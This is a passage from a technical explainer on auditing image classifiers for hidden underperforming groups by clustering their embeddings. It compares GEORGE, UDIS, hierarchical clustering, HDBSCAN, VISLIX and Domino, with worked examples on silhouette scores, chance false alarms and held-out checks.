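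| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: eights | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| CelebA: blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Skin lesions: benign, no patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Skin lesions: benign, biopsied | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |

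The three groups that depend on the loss component have high recall and low precision. The cluster for waterbirds on land works out to about 270 images, roughly a quarter of the training waterbirds. About 51 of those images, or one in five, show birds on land, which is nearly four times the proportion among all training waterbirds, but the rest show birds over water.

The eights are better evidence for over-clustering. They make up about one in eighty images in their class, yet in most runs one cluster contained three-quarters of them and consisted mostly of eights.

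Low precision distorts the accuracy measured in a cluster. If a share $p$ of the cluster belongs to the error group,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{cluster}} = p\,\text{Acc}_{\text{group}} + (1 - p)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{others}}$$

Sohoni and colleagues compared the ordinary classifier's accuracy on its worst cluster with its true worst-group accuracy:

| | Average accuracy | Worst cluster | True worst group |
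|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the clusters made the problem look less severe than it was, but they came much closer to the truth than the average accuracy did. With a precision of 0.14, the CelebA cluster should have hidden more of the problem. If the other 86% of its images had been typical, with an accuracy near 95.7%, the cluster's accuracy would have been about 88%. Its actual accuracy of 56.7% implies that the classifier got only about 59% of those other images right. This assumes that the worst cluster is the one that held the blond men and that the precision carries over from training to test images.

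The estimate is close partly because clustering the loss component gathers misclassified images of all kinds. Any classifier that makes errors will have such a cluster, so the cluster's low accuracy isn't evidence of an error group until someone finds a trait that the images share.

On the digits, the classifier instead did slightly worse on the worst cluster than on the worst annotated group. That cluster often consisted of sevens written with a bar through the stem, on which the classifier's accuracy was below 90%. The annotation only distinguished the ten digits, so it had no separate group for barred sevens. When a classifier does worse on a cluster than on any known group, the cluster may be a real group that nobody has listed.

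### Retraining on the clusters

Using the clusters as groups for group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on all three of these datasets. The improvement, as a fraction of the gain possible with the true group labels, varied widely between datasets.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
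| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |

GEORGE closed 47% of the gap on Waterbirds, 62% on the digits and 27% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell slightly, for example from 97.3% to 95.7% on Waterbirds.

Lowering the loss on this cluster helps waterbirds on land, even though four of every five images in it come from other groups, because it holds almost all of the waterbirds on land and the classifier also finds the other images difficult. A further test suggests that the impure clusters were better for training than for measurement. When Sohoni and colleagues used the true validation groups to choose among the saved versions of the retrained Waterbirds network, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.8%. About half of the shortfall against true labels therefore came from choosing the wrong version, because accuracy on the worst cluster was an imperfect guide.

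On CelebA the same change gave only 54.9%, so the problem there was the training groups. GEORGE did worse than two controls that ran group DRO on groups with no information about gender: the two hair-colour classes, and random subsets of those classes. So the 13-point gain on CelebA can't be credited to the clusters. Only switching to BiT embeddings fixed the problem.

Sohoni and colleagues also suggest estimating the improvement from retraining, when the true groups are unknown, by comparing accuracy on the worst cluster before and after. This works on CelebA, where accuracy rose 14.1 points on the worst cluster and 13.4 on blond men. It fails on Waterbirds, where accuracy rose only 1.5 points on the worst cluster but 12.9 on the true worst group. In the conference version, Sohoni and colleagues reported 93.5% accuracy for the retrained network on its worst Waterbirds cluster instead of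 78.3%, which would have overstated the improvement. I wouldn't trust this comparison on a new dataset.

### Coloured patches and biopsies in skin images

The most useful result came from data in which the groups weren't planted. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes images of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant. About half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch on the skin next to the lesion. These images all came from one collection in the archive, so the patch indicates where a picture was taken and has no medical meaning. But it makes the images very easy to classify as benign.

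Clustering separated out the images with a patch, and in 70% of runs it also divided those without one. In one of the clusters this produced, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. Neither the classifier nor the clustering was given any information about biopsies. Sohoni and colleagues recognised the pattern afterwards from the images' records.

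They measured the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random malignant image a higher malignancy score than a random benign one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Benign images compared with the malignant ones | AUROC of the ordinary classifier |
|---|---|
| All | 0.957 |
| Without a patch | 0.922 |
| Without a patch, biopsied | 0.875 |

Images in which a patch reveals the diagnosis thus raise the headline figure of 0.957 considerably. The classifier does worst on the lesions that doctors also found hard, where help would be most useful. A hospital that chose a decision threshold from the combined figures would get a different balance of false positives and false negatives on those lesions than it intended.

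Retraining didn't help. With GEORGE's clusters, the AUROC was 0.912 on images without a patch and 0.876 on the biopsied ones. The conference version had shown a small gain on the biopsied images, from 0.872 to 0.881, but that was over five runs with overlapping error margins, and the gain disappeared over ten runs. Group DRO with the true patch labels didn't help either, and didn't even lower the training loss on images without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently harder, in which case the group is still worth finding.

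### When there are too many clusters

Sohoni and colleagues tested the effect of $k$, the number of clusters in each class, by retraining on the digits with $k$ fixed. Each class contains five digits.

| Clusters per class | Worst-group accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |

Performance rose as the number of clusters increased to the true number of digits, then fell slowly. Using twice as many clusters as digits did almost no harm, but with 100 clusters the network did worse than one trained in the ordinary way, which reached 93.9%. The paper attributes the decline to clusters becoming fragmented and less meaningful. With 100 clusters, the one with the highest loss will often be a few unrelated, difficult images. The paper reports similar trends on the other datasets but gives no figures.

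The full GEORGE procedure reached 95.7% on the digits, no better than fixing $k$ at 5 or 10. Its advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the right $k$. These figures don't show the significant improvement over standard clustering that Sohoni and colleagues report.

Too many clusters also make worst-case performance harder to measure. Sohoni and colleagues warn that spurious clusters make the estimates too pessimistic and unstable. The reported worst case is the lowest score across all clusters, and with many small clusters, that score will be low partly by chance. Rerunning the clustering from a different random start divides the data differently and produces a different minimum.

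A few mislabelled images can also look just like a rare error group, since both are small and have very low accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues changed GEORGE to drop small clusters, and it still gained about three points on the digits when they deliberately corrupted some of the labels. This worked as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than images in its smallest group. With more wrong labels, any size limit that removes them can remove the rare group too. Sohoni and colleagues didn't try this on Waterbirds, because its smallest group is too small.

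### Choosing the number of clusters

Choosing $k$ by the highest silhouette score can merge small groups. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) tested this method on networks of linked points with known clusters. When the clusters were well separated and similar in size, the method consistently gave the right number. When one cluster was much larger than the others, it often gave too few, for example two instead of three, because merging the two small clusters raised the score. When the separation was weak, it almost never gave the right number.

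The mechanism also applies outside networks. In a hypothetical dataset, one large cluster has 900 images and two small clusters have 50 each. Images in the large cluster are on average 2 units from each other, 5 from the first small cluster and 7 from the second. The small clusters are 4 units apart, and the images within each are 1 unit apart.

| | Three clusters | Small clusters merged |
|---|---|---|
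| Score of images in the large cluster | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Mean score of images in the small clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Average over all images | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average over clusters | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Merging moves the "nearest other cluster" further away for the 900 images, from 5 units to 6. Their scores rise slightly, and there are so many of them that the overall average rises too, even though the small clusters have become much worse. Averaging within each cluster first and then across clusters is an easy change, and with it the merge lowers the score instead. Sohoni and colleagues describe their criterion as an average per cluster, so GEORGE should be less prone to this error than methods that use the usual version of the score.

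Another option is to plot the average silhouette score against $k$ and choose the "knee", the point where the curve bends, instead of the maximum. *A Comparative Analysis of Clustering Algorithms for Characterizing Surface Ocean Variability* (2026) does this to find the most complex natural structure before the clusters start to fragment. That is close to the aim of an audit, although the paper's data describe sea currents, not images. However, where a curve bends can be a matter of opinion. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) reports the criticism that the older "elbow" rule, which looks for a bend in the k-means objective, gives an unclear number of clusters because nobody has properly defined an elbow.

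On image embeddings, there may be no clear bend or peak. *Redefining non-IID Data in Federated Learning for Computer Vision Tasks* (2025) computed the score for values of $k$ between 2 and 32 and found that it was still rising slowly after 16. The paper uses 16 partly because more clusters would take more computing time.

None of these rules uses the size of the smallest group the user cares about, which seems a better starting point for an audit. Someone who wants to find groups of 50 in a class of 1,000 should try about 20 clusters, even if the silhouette score is highest at three, and then check the weak ones on new images. Fewer clusters can be enough when the embedding separates the groups well. With the digits, it would take about 80 equal-sized clusters to isolate the eights, yet five clusters gave the best retraining result.

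### One group in several pieces

Over-clustering also splits real groups. In the skin data, the best single cluster for benign images without a patch contained only 59% of them. Sohoni and colleagues had the patch labels, so they could combine the clusters that made up this group, which raised recall above 97% and kept precision above 99%. One of the splits was useful because it separated the biopsied lesions from the others.

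Such cuts are fairly harmless for retraining. If all the pieces of an error group have a high loss, group DRO will give weight to each of them. The experiment by Sagawa and colleagues in which 64 groups replaced four also suggests that unnecessary divisions remove only part of the benefit. The cuts are more harmful when a person is looking for a pattern. If the 50 difficult images from the opening example end up in five clusters of ten, each cluster's 40% accuracy is based on only ten images, and the viewer has to notice that all five clusters share the same trait.

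One answer is to merge the pieces again. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* proposes over-clustering first, then merging small clusters that probably belong to the same group and leaving well-isolated ones alone. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes similar methods, which form many sub-clusters of similar size and join adjacent ones. According to the paper, these methods are complicated and their running time grows with the square of the number of images. For CelebA's 162,770 training images, that means about 13 billion pairs. The alternative it describes gives more weight to images in small clusters while the clusters form. This avoids the merging but also gives outliers more influence.

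Merging clusters by distance alone can put small groups back into larger ones. Waterbirds on land may lie right next to waterbirds on water in the embedding, so a rule that joins neighbours would combine them. An auditor can reduce this risk by joining two neighbouring clusters only if the classifier does badly on both and gives their images the same wrong label. The wrong-label condition helps only when there are more than two labels.

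Ranking the pieces is simpler than merging them. Ranking by the number of errors beyond what the class average predicts works better than sorting by accuracy, which puts the smallest clusters at the top, since four images with three errors have an accuracy of 25%. In the opening example, the average error rate is 5.85%, so the cluster of four has about 2.8 more errors than expected, a ten-image fragment of the error group has 5.4 more, and the intact group of 50 has 27 more. The fragments therefore rank above the accidental cluster, but still far below where the intact group would rank.

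## Hierarchical clustering and where to cut the tree

Over-clustering can split an error group across several clusters, and merging those clusters can absorb the group into a larger one. Hierarchical clustering keeps both the small clusters and the larger ones they form, so an auditor doesn't have to choose between them in advance. It produces a tree in which each leaf is a single image, each branching point is a cluster containing everything below it, and the root is the whole dataset. *Cutting* the tree means choosing a set of branches that together contain every image exactly once.

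### Ward's rule

Most methods build the tree from the bottom up. They start with every image in its own cluster, merge two clusters, and repeat until only one is left. Under the rule that Joe Ward published in 1963, the algorithm always merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance between the images and the centres of their clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ images and centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, a merge adds

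$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Suppose three images lie at positions 0, 2 and 5 on a line. Merging the images at 0 and 2 adds $\frac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$, while merging those at 2 and 5 adds 4.5, so the algorithm merges 0 and 2. The centre of this pair is at 1, and merging it with the image at 5 adds $\frac{2 \times 1}{3} \times 4^2 \approx 10.7$.

The fraction in the formula is large when both clusters are large and small when either one is small. If five images lie 6 units from a cluster of 500, merging them adds 178 to the sum. Merging two clusters of 500 that are only 1 unit apart adds 250, so Ward's rule absorbs the five distant images first. K-means also favors clusters of similar size, because both methods are designed to keep the same sum low. But in a tree the five images still have their own branch further down, and a lower cut will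 separate them again.

Cutting the tree at 50 clusters instead of 20 only splits some of the 20, whereas separate k-means runs with 20 and 50 clusters may divide the images in unrelated ways. An auditor who finds a cluster with a high error rate can look at the cluster above it to see whether the problem extends further, or at the clusters below it to see whether one of them contains most of the errors. The auditor can also cut deeper in some branches than in others. However, the algorithm never undoes a bad merge, and it normally needs the distances between all pairs of images.

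The right depth for the cut depends on what the auditor wants. A score that rewards pure clusters favours low cuts, because a cluster of one image is always pure, while a score that rewards keeping each group in one cluster favours high cuts. Konforti and colleagues prefer purity, and give the example of a broad group of blond men that may hide separate failures on young men and on men with rosy cheeks.

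### UDIS step by step

Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *UDIS*, use a Ward tree to look for error groups without any group labels:

1. Compute the classifier's penultimate-layer features for the test images. If an image can have several labels, use only the images for which the classifier predicts the label under study.
2. Build a tree with Ward's rule.
3. Search for the cut with the highest average silhouette score. During the search, treat the largest branches with 100% accuracy as single clusters.
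4. Limit clusters to between 5 and 100 images, so that a person can look through them.
5. Keep the clusters whose accuracy is below two-thirds of the overall accuracy, and list them from worst to best.
6. Beside each one, show the nearest cluster with high accuracy, using the distance between average feature vectors. Add heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which mark the image regions that contributed to each prediction.

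Treating perfect branches as single clusters keeps the search from dividing images the classifier already handles well. The size limit may matter more than the silhouette score. If the best-scoring cut has clusters of 1,000 images, the limit forces a much finer cut.

In the last step, the viewer compares two sets of images that the classifier represents similarly but classifies with very different accuracy. Whatever differs between the sets may cause the errors.

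### What UDIS found

Krishnakumar and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling, and it reached 92% accuracy. The heatmaps highlighted an artefact above the person's head in one weak cluster and the area around the collarbone in another, neither of which is related to smiling. But the comparison cluster for the first case contained a similar artefact, and there the heatmaps highlighted the mouth and the network classified the images correctly, so the artefact alone can't explain the errors.

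Krishnakumar and colleagues then planted a bias by removing some of the training images so that black hair went with smiling and other hair went with not smiling. The retrained network had 93% accuracy, and the heatmaps for its worst clusters centred on the hair. UDIS also returned a cluster of people in hats. They consider this consistent with the planted bias, because CelebA's annotations are unlikely to list a person in a hat as having black hair.

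The last test used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and a network that assigns any of 80 object labels to each image. In the worst cluster for "cup", every image contained a screen. For "bed", UDIS found images of teddy bears without a bed. The network had probably learned that these objects often appear together. UDIS clusters only images for which the network predicts the label, so it can find images wrongly labeled "cup" but not images where the network misses a real cup.

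This evidence is mainly qualitative. Krishnakumar and colleagues show example images and heatmaps, and the reader judges whether the images share a trait. Even for the planted bias, where the right answer is known, they don't report how many clusters pointed to hair or what share of the affected images the clusters contained. They acknowledge that a weak cluster may not reflect a spurious correlation. UDIS also can't find a correlation that leaves test accuracy unchanged or improves it.

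### If the silhouette score has several peaks

Krishnakumar and colleagues state that the silhouette score rises to a single peak and then falls as the cut moves through the tree. They reason that clustering is poor at the top, where all images are together, and at the bottom, where each image is alone. This explains the low scores at both ends but doesn't rule out several peaks in between.

When data has structure at two scales, the average silhouette score can peak at more than one number of clusters. Suppose ten equally large clumps of images form two distant groups of five. Images are 1 unit apart within a clump, 10 units apart between clumps in the same group, and 100 units apart between groups. The score is about 0.92 with two clusters, falls to 0.36 with four, and rises to 0.90 with ten.

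UDIS finds its peak by binary search. It checks whether the score is rising or falling at the midpoint of the possible cuts, discards the half where the score appears to be lower, and repeats on the other half. If the score has a single peak, this finds the best cut after very few checks. In the example, a search between 2 and 16 clusters would start at 9. The score is rising there, so the search would discard everything below 9 and end at 10 clusters, without checking 2 clusters, where the score is higher.

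The mistake is harmless in this case, and ten clusters would probably be more useful for an audit. But the result depended on where the midpoint fell, and on real data a small bump in the score could lead the search to an arbitrary cut. Computing the score at many cuts and plotting it is safer. The tree already exists, so the only extra computation is the scoring.

### Clusters that fail by chance

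Krishnakumar and colleagues observed that each split in the tree gave one cluster with relatively high accuracy and one with relatively low accuracy. Almost any split does this, including a random one, because two clusters rarely have exactly the same accuracy. The difference is worth investigating only if it is large enough and measured on enough images.

The UDIS filter doesn't take the number of images into account. Suppose a classifier has 94% accuracy and its errors fall completely at random. The filter then keeps clusters with an accuracy below 62.7%. A cluster of five passes if it has two or more errors, which happens with probability

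$$1 - 0.94^5 - 5 \times 0.06 \times 0.94^4 \approx 3.2\%$$

The same calculation for larger clusters gives very different results.

| Images in the cluster | Errors needed to pass the filter | Probability | Expected false alarms among 200 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3.2% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.001% | 0.002 |
| 50 | 19 | less than one in ten billion | practically none |

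With 200 clusters of five images, there would be about six clusters that the classifier often gets wrong for no real reason. A person who saw heatmaps beside the images could probably still think of an explanation for some of these clusters.

The filter also discards large clusters with obvious problems. For example, it rejects a cluster of 100 images with 70% accuracy because the accuracy is too high. But that cluster has 30 errors where we would expect six, and the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a trillion.

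A significance test handles both cases better. *FreaAI* (2021), a method for finding weak groups in test data, uses the probability that a random draw of the same size would contain at least as many errors. A large group can then rank above a small one even if its accuracy is slightly higher. The significance threshold should depend on the number of groups, since *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that in small samples many of the groups found may look bad by chance. The simplest adjustment, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 clusters, the usual 5% becomes 0.025%, and a cluster of five would need four errors to count.

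### Measuring accuracy again on held-out images

These probabilities assume that nobody used the errors to form the clusters. UDIS violates this assumption by keeping branches without errors whole while it searches for a cut. A person who explores the tree and stops wherever the accuracy looks worst violates it far more. Selecting the worst of many clusters also underestimates their true accuracy on average.

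To fix both problems, the auditor divides the test images into two halves and builds and cuts the tree on one half. The auditor then assigns each image in the other half to the nearest cluster centre and measures accuracy on those images only. If the errors were random, accuracy in the suspicious clusters should return to about 94%.

This helps even with tiny clusters. Suppose each of the 200 clusters has five images in each half. The chance of at least two errors in each half is 3.2% squared, or about 0.1%, so the expected number of false alarms drops from 6.4 to 0.2. A real error group where the classifier is 40% accurate would still have two or more errors among five new images 91% of the time. However, only half of the images are available for building the tree, so a rare group may be too small to find.

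"Held-out" can mean that the classifier hasn't trained on the images, or that the clustering hasn't used them either. UDIS and the experiments in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) use test images, which are held out in the first sense. This prevents memorised images from hiding the errors, but ruling out clusters that arose by chance requires images held out in the second sense.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of check to a tree built from the top down, using student records rather than images. The algorithm starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which a chosen measure of bias has the highest standard deviation. If the measure is whether a prediction is right or wrong, that is the cluster with an error rate closest to 50%, and the algorithm never needs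 to split a cluster without errors.

One bias detection method uses part of the data to form the clusters and another part to test whether the most deviating cluster differs from the rest. In tests, combining this split with a Bonferroni correction prevented the method from reporting a bias where none existed. On the records of more than 250,000 students whom a Dutch agency had scored for the risk of misusing grants, the most affected cluster contained more students in vocational education who lived near their parents. This matched earlier findings about students with a non-European migration background, although the clustering had no data on migration.

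Testing a cluster on held-out images can rule out chance as the explanation for its low accuracy, but it can't establish that the errors have a common cause. A cluster whose images are merely near the decision boundary will also have low accuracy on new images.

### A control with random clusters

Random clusters of the same sizes provide another check. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) use them in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* to test whether a network's performance depends on low-level properties such as sharpness and noise. They argue that classifiers learn to ignore these properties, so the failures these properties cause may not show up in the penultimate layer. They describe each X-ray by how much of its signal lies at coarse and fine scales, rather than by a learned embedding.

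They first formed between 2 and 10 clusters with a relative of k-means and measured how much AUROC varied between them. For comparison, they shuffled the images into random clusters with the same sizes and mix of labels, so small or unbalanced clusters couldn't explain any difference. Over 50 repetitions, AUROC consistently varied more between the real clusters than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much.

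They then built a bottom-up tree with *average linkage*, which merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their images. Unlike Ward's rule, it doesn't penalize large merges, so a small, distant cluster can stay separate longer. They stopped merging when the smallest average distance reached the median distance between all pairs of images, so the number of clusters depended on the data. They combined all clusters with fewer than ten images into one group of outliers.

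Performance on the outliers differed markedly from the average on nearly every dataset. It was often worse, but not always. On collapsed lung tissue, for example, it was worse in two of the three outside collections and better in the third. Halimi and colleagues take this as strong evidence that unusual images produce unusual performance. But they report the random control only for the earlier clusters, and a small group's performance would often be far above or below the average by chance. The outliers also don't form an error group in the usual sense, since they may have nothing in common except being unlike the other images.

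### HDBSCAN

Ward's rule and k-means assign every image to a cluster, whereas HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) clusters only the images in dense regions and labels the rest *noise*. It can also cut different branches of the tree at different heights.

It begins by adjusting the distances. For each image $a$, the core distance $c_m(a)$ is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, and the adjusted distance between two images is

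$$d_m(a,b) = \max\left(c_m(a),\; c_m(b),\; d(a,b)\right)$$

Two images 1 unit apart in the middle of a dense clump usually still count as 1 unit apart. If two equally close images lie by themselves, with their fifth-nearest neighbours 5 units away, they count as 5 units apart when $m = 5$, so a stray pair isn't easily mistaken for a cluster.

HDBSCAN then builds a tree by joining the closest images under this distance. The permitted distance shrinks from the root down, so clusters split and isolated images drop out. Pieces below a minimum size count as images dropping out, not as new clusters. For each remaining split, the algorithm adds up how long images stay in the whole cluster as the required density rises, does the same for its parts, and keeps whichever has the larger total. The result can therefore include both a compact clump and a loose one, which a single cut through an ordinary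 distance tree may not achieve.

The value of $m$ also limits how small a group HDBSCAN can find. *Beyond Benchmarks* sets $m$ to 25 and the minimum cluster size to 5. The core distances in an isolated group of 15 images then depend on images outside the group, so HDBSCAN will probably label the group as noise even though it exceeds the minimum size.

In that paper's test on 887 photographs of dogs, HDBSCAN left 53% of the images unassigned. The classifier was 91% accurate on these images and 90% accurate overall, so about half of its errors were among them and would be missed by anyone who looked only at the nine clusters. The weakest cluster, which the vision-language model described as blurred images with cluttered backgrounds, had 14 images and an accuracy of 71%. Four or more errors among 14 images would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If each of the nine clusters had that chance,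 at least one would look this weak in about a third of audits. The cluster is a reasonable lead but needs checking on new photographs.

### Tuning HDBSCAN

*Beyond Benchmarks* chose its clustering method and settings by silhouette score, but its own results show that a high score doesn't guarantee useful clusters. When the researchers damaged each dog photograph in one of five ways, HDBSCAN returned three clusters, which mixed snow with rain and motion blur with blacked-out slices. The score was still 0.87, up from 0.67 on the undamaged images. On 289 images of military vehicles from three videos, the score was 0.83, but the clusters largely followed the videos. The classifier was 44% accurate on one cluster, which matched almost exactly the video on which it was already known to do badly, so the video's file name would have given the same information.

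*ProbeLLM* (2026), a paper on language models, measures how consistently pairs of failures stay together in HDBSCAN's clusters when the settings change. The average ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model, which the paper describes as largely stable. At the lower end, though, the choice of settings clearly affects which failures a person would see together.

*FailureScope* (2026) groups test tasks mainly by which language models fail on them. HDBSCAN found 25 clusters, which the paper divides further into sub-clusters, and left only 3% of the tasks as noise. The silhouette score was just 0.119. To show that this was better than chance, the researchers shuffled the pattern of failures 1,000 times and recalculated the score each time, using the cluster labels from the real data. Those labels were chosen to fit the real data, so they would tend to fit shuffled data worse even if the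 original clusters were meaningless. Clustering each shuffled dataset again would be a fairer test, but the paper rejects this because it would take too much computation.

### VISLIX and the errors of object detectors

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses HDBSCAN to study object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. A *false positive* is a box that doesn't match a real object closely enough, and a *false negative* is an object the detector misses. One street scene can contain several of each, so a single vector for the whole image isn't enough.

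VISLIX embeds each detection separately, using the encoder of a pretrained image-text model. It joins a vector for the contents of the detection's box to one for a region twice as large, which includes the surroundings. UMAP reduces the combined vector to ten dimensions, and HDBSCAN clusters only the false positives and false negatives. Yan and colleagues tried two to ten dimensions and saw no significant difference. They chose the other main settings by silhouette score.

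Clustering only the errors may produce a dense cluster even where the detector works well. For example, if most photographs of cars show streets, most errors will probably occur on streets too. VISLIX addresses this by adding correct detections after clustering. It computes the average distance from each error in a cluster to its nearest neighbour and adds every correct detection that lies closer than this to any of the errors. It then calculates the cluster's precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). These figures depend on the distance rule, so they are better for ranking clusters than for estimating performance.

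Yan and colleagues trained four detectors on PASCAL, a standard collection of photographs. For cars, VISLIX found 13 clusters among 395 errors. One consisted mostly of airport scenes, where the detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars. Another showed motorcycles and had a precision of only 0.12. For people, VISLIX found 24 clusters but missed a dense group of people with horses, which an engineer noticed on a plot of the embeddings and selected by hand. Precision in that group was 0.32. Errors that HDBSCAN labels as noise may therefore still be related, and are worth checking too.

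The engineers chose eight groups of the person detector's errors, and Yan and colleagues trained the detector for one more round on similar images from the training set. Mean average precision, a standard measure of detector performance, rose from 75.4% to between 78.5% and 78.8%, depending on how they selected the images. Another round on the original training set lowered it to 72.7%. The groups were useful for choosing training data, but the researchers measured the improvement on the same validation images in which they had found the groups. People had also selected and added groups, so the gain doesn't show how well HDBSCAN would do by itself.

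An adapted version of VISLIX produced 28 clusters from 1,199 Waterbirds validation images. The classifier's accuracy was below 70% in five of them, compared with 85.7% overall. One of the five contained gadwalls and mallards that the classifier took for landbirds, and another contained kingfishers near water that it took for waterbirds. A third contained towhees in forests. Towhees are landbirds, but the dataset labels these as waterbirds, so at least some of the apparent errors came from the labels.

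## Bringing the model's errors into the clustering

K-means, Ward's rule and HDBSCAN group images by how a network represents them, and researchers usually measure the classifier's accuracy only after clustering, so nothing in the procedure specifically groups misclassified images together. If waterbirds cluster by species and pose, each cluster may contain a few birds on land, and the classifier's accuracy will then be nearly the same in every cluster.

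d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, ran into a version of this problem with FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 photographs of faces. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict each person's perceived gender and clustered its features with GEORGE. The images in each of the three worst clusters had the same label but little else in common. Odd camera angles, bad lighting and partly covered faces were all mixed together.

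Using the errors alone doesn't work either. An image's *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, so confident errors have a high loss. The FairFace images with the highest losses were just as varied as GEORGE's clusters. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the highest losses often came from unexpected labels, such as "pizza" for a photograph of a squirrel holding a piece of pizza in a tree.

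One compromise is to add the loss to the embedding as one more number and cluster as before. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often misses the groups with low accuracy, probably because the other dimensions outweigh the loss. For example, if an embedding has 512 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random images is about 1,024. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 5% has a loss of 3, which adds only 9 to the squared distance from an image with no loss. Multiplying the loss by 20 would add 3,600 instead, but the clusters would then mostly separate errors from correct predictions, regardless of what the images showed.

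### A mixture model over embeddings, labels and predictions

Domino, the method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, extends a Gaussian mixture model to include the true and predicted labels. Each component $j$ has a share $\pi_j$ of the images and a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$. It also has one set of probabilities for the true labels, $p_j$, and another for the predicted labels, $\hat p_j$. The model maximises

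$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j \, N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,\left[p_j(y_i)\,\hat p_j(\hat y_i)\right]^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the embedding, true label and predicted label of image $i$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much agreement in labels and predictions counts compared with visual similarity. The procedure has four steps:

1. Embed the images with an image-text model such as CLIP, and reduce large embeddings to 128 dimensions.
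2. Start each of 25 components with images from one cell of the *confusion matrix*, the table of true labels against predicted labels. With two labels there are four cells, so each cell gets at least six components.
3. Calculate how probable it is that each image belongs to each component, re-estimate the components from these probabilities, and repeat.
4. Return the $\hat k$ components with the largest gap between true and predicted labels, $\sum_c |\hat p_j(c) - p_j(c)|$. The number $\hat k$ is smaller than 25, because the model also forms components on which the classifier does well.

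The starting point matters because, when Eyuboglu and colleagues started from k-means clusters of the embeddings, the components mixed different kinds of errors with correct predictions.

The gap in the last step is 2 for a component of waterbirds that the classifier always calls landbirds, and 0 for a component it always gets right. It would also be 0 for a component with equal numbers of waterbirds called landbirds and landbirds called waterbirds, even though every prediction is wrong. The clustering model discourages such mixed components because it treats the true and predicted labels as independent within a component. Each image in the mixed component therefore gets a label term of $\frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac14$, compared with 1 if the two kinds of error have separate components.

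A small example shows what the weight does. Suppose two equally large components contain only waterbirds. Component A has birds on water, 5% of which the classifier calls landbirds. Component B has birds on land, 80% of which it calls landbirds. Misclassification multiplies an image's odds of belonging to B by $(0.80/0.05)^\gamma = 16^\gamma$, and correct classification multiplies its odds of belonging to A by $(0.95/0.20)^\gamma = 4.75^\gamma$. With the components held fixed, three images would be assigned as follows.

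| Image | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified bird on a beach in front of trees | 5 to 1 for A | 3 to 1 for B | B, almost certainly |
| Misclassified blurry bird on a lake | 1,000 to 1 for A | 63 to 1 for A | a billion to 1 for B |
| Correctly classified bird in a forest | 1,000 to 1 for B | 211 to 1 for B | 5,800 to 1 for A |

At $\gamma = 0$ the model is an ordinary Gaussian mixture, and the bird on the beach is grouped with the birds on water. At $\gamma = 1$ all three images go where a person would put them. At $\gamma = 10$ component B contains errors of every kind and no longer includes the birds on land that the classifier gets right. A viewer would find it harder to see what the images share, and would think the classifier always fails on land.

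Eyuboglu and colleagues nevertheless use $\gamma = 10$. Real embeddings can favour a component by far more than 1,000 to 1, so this weight is less extreme than it looks. If the centres of two components differ by three-quarters of a standard deviation in each of 128 dimensions, a typical image's embedding favours its own component by more than $10^{15}$ to 1, which outweighs $16^{10} \approx 10^{12}$. The right weight therefore depends on the embedding. They advise lowering it when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them, so someone has to inspect the results to choose it.

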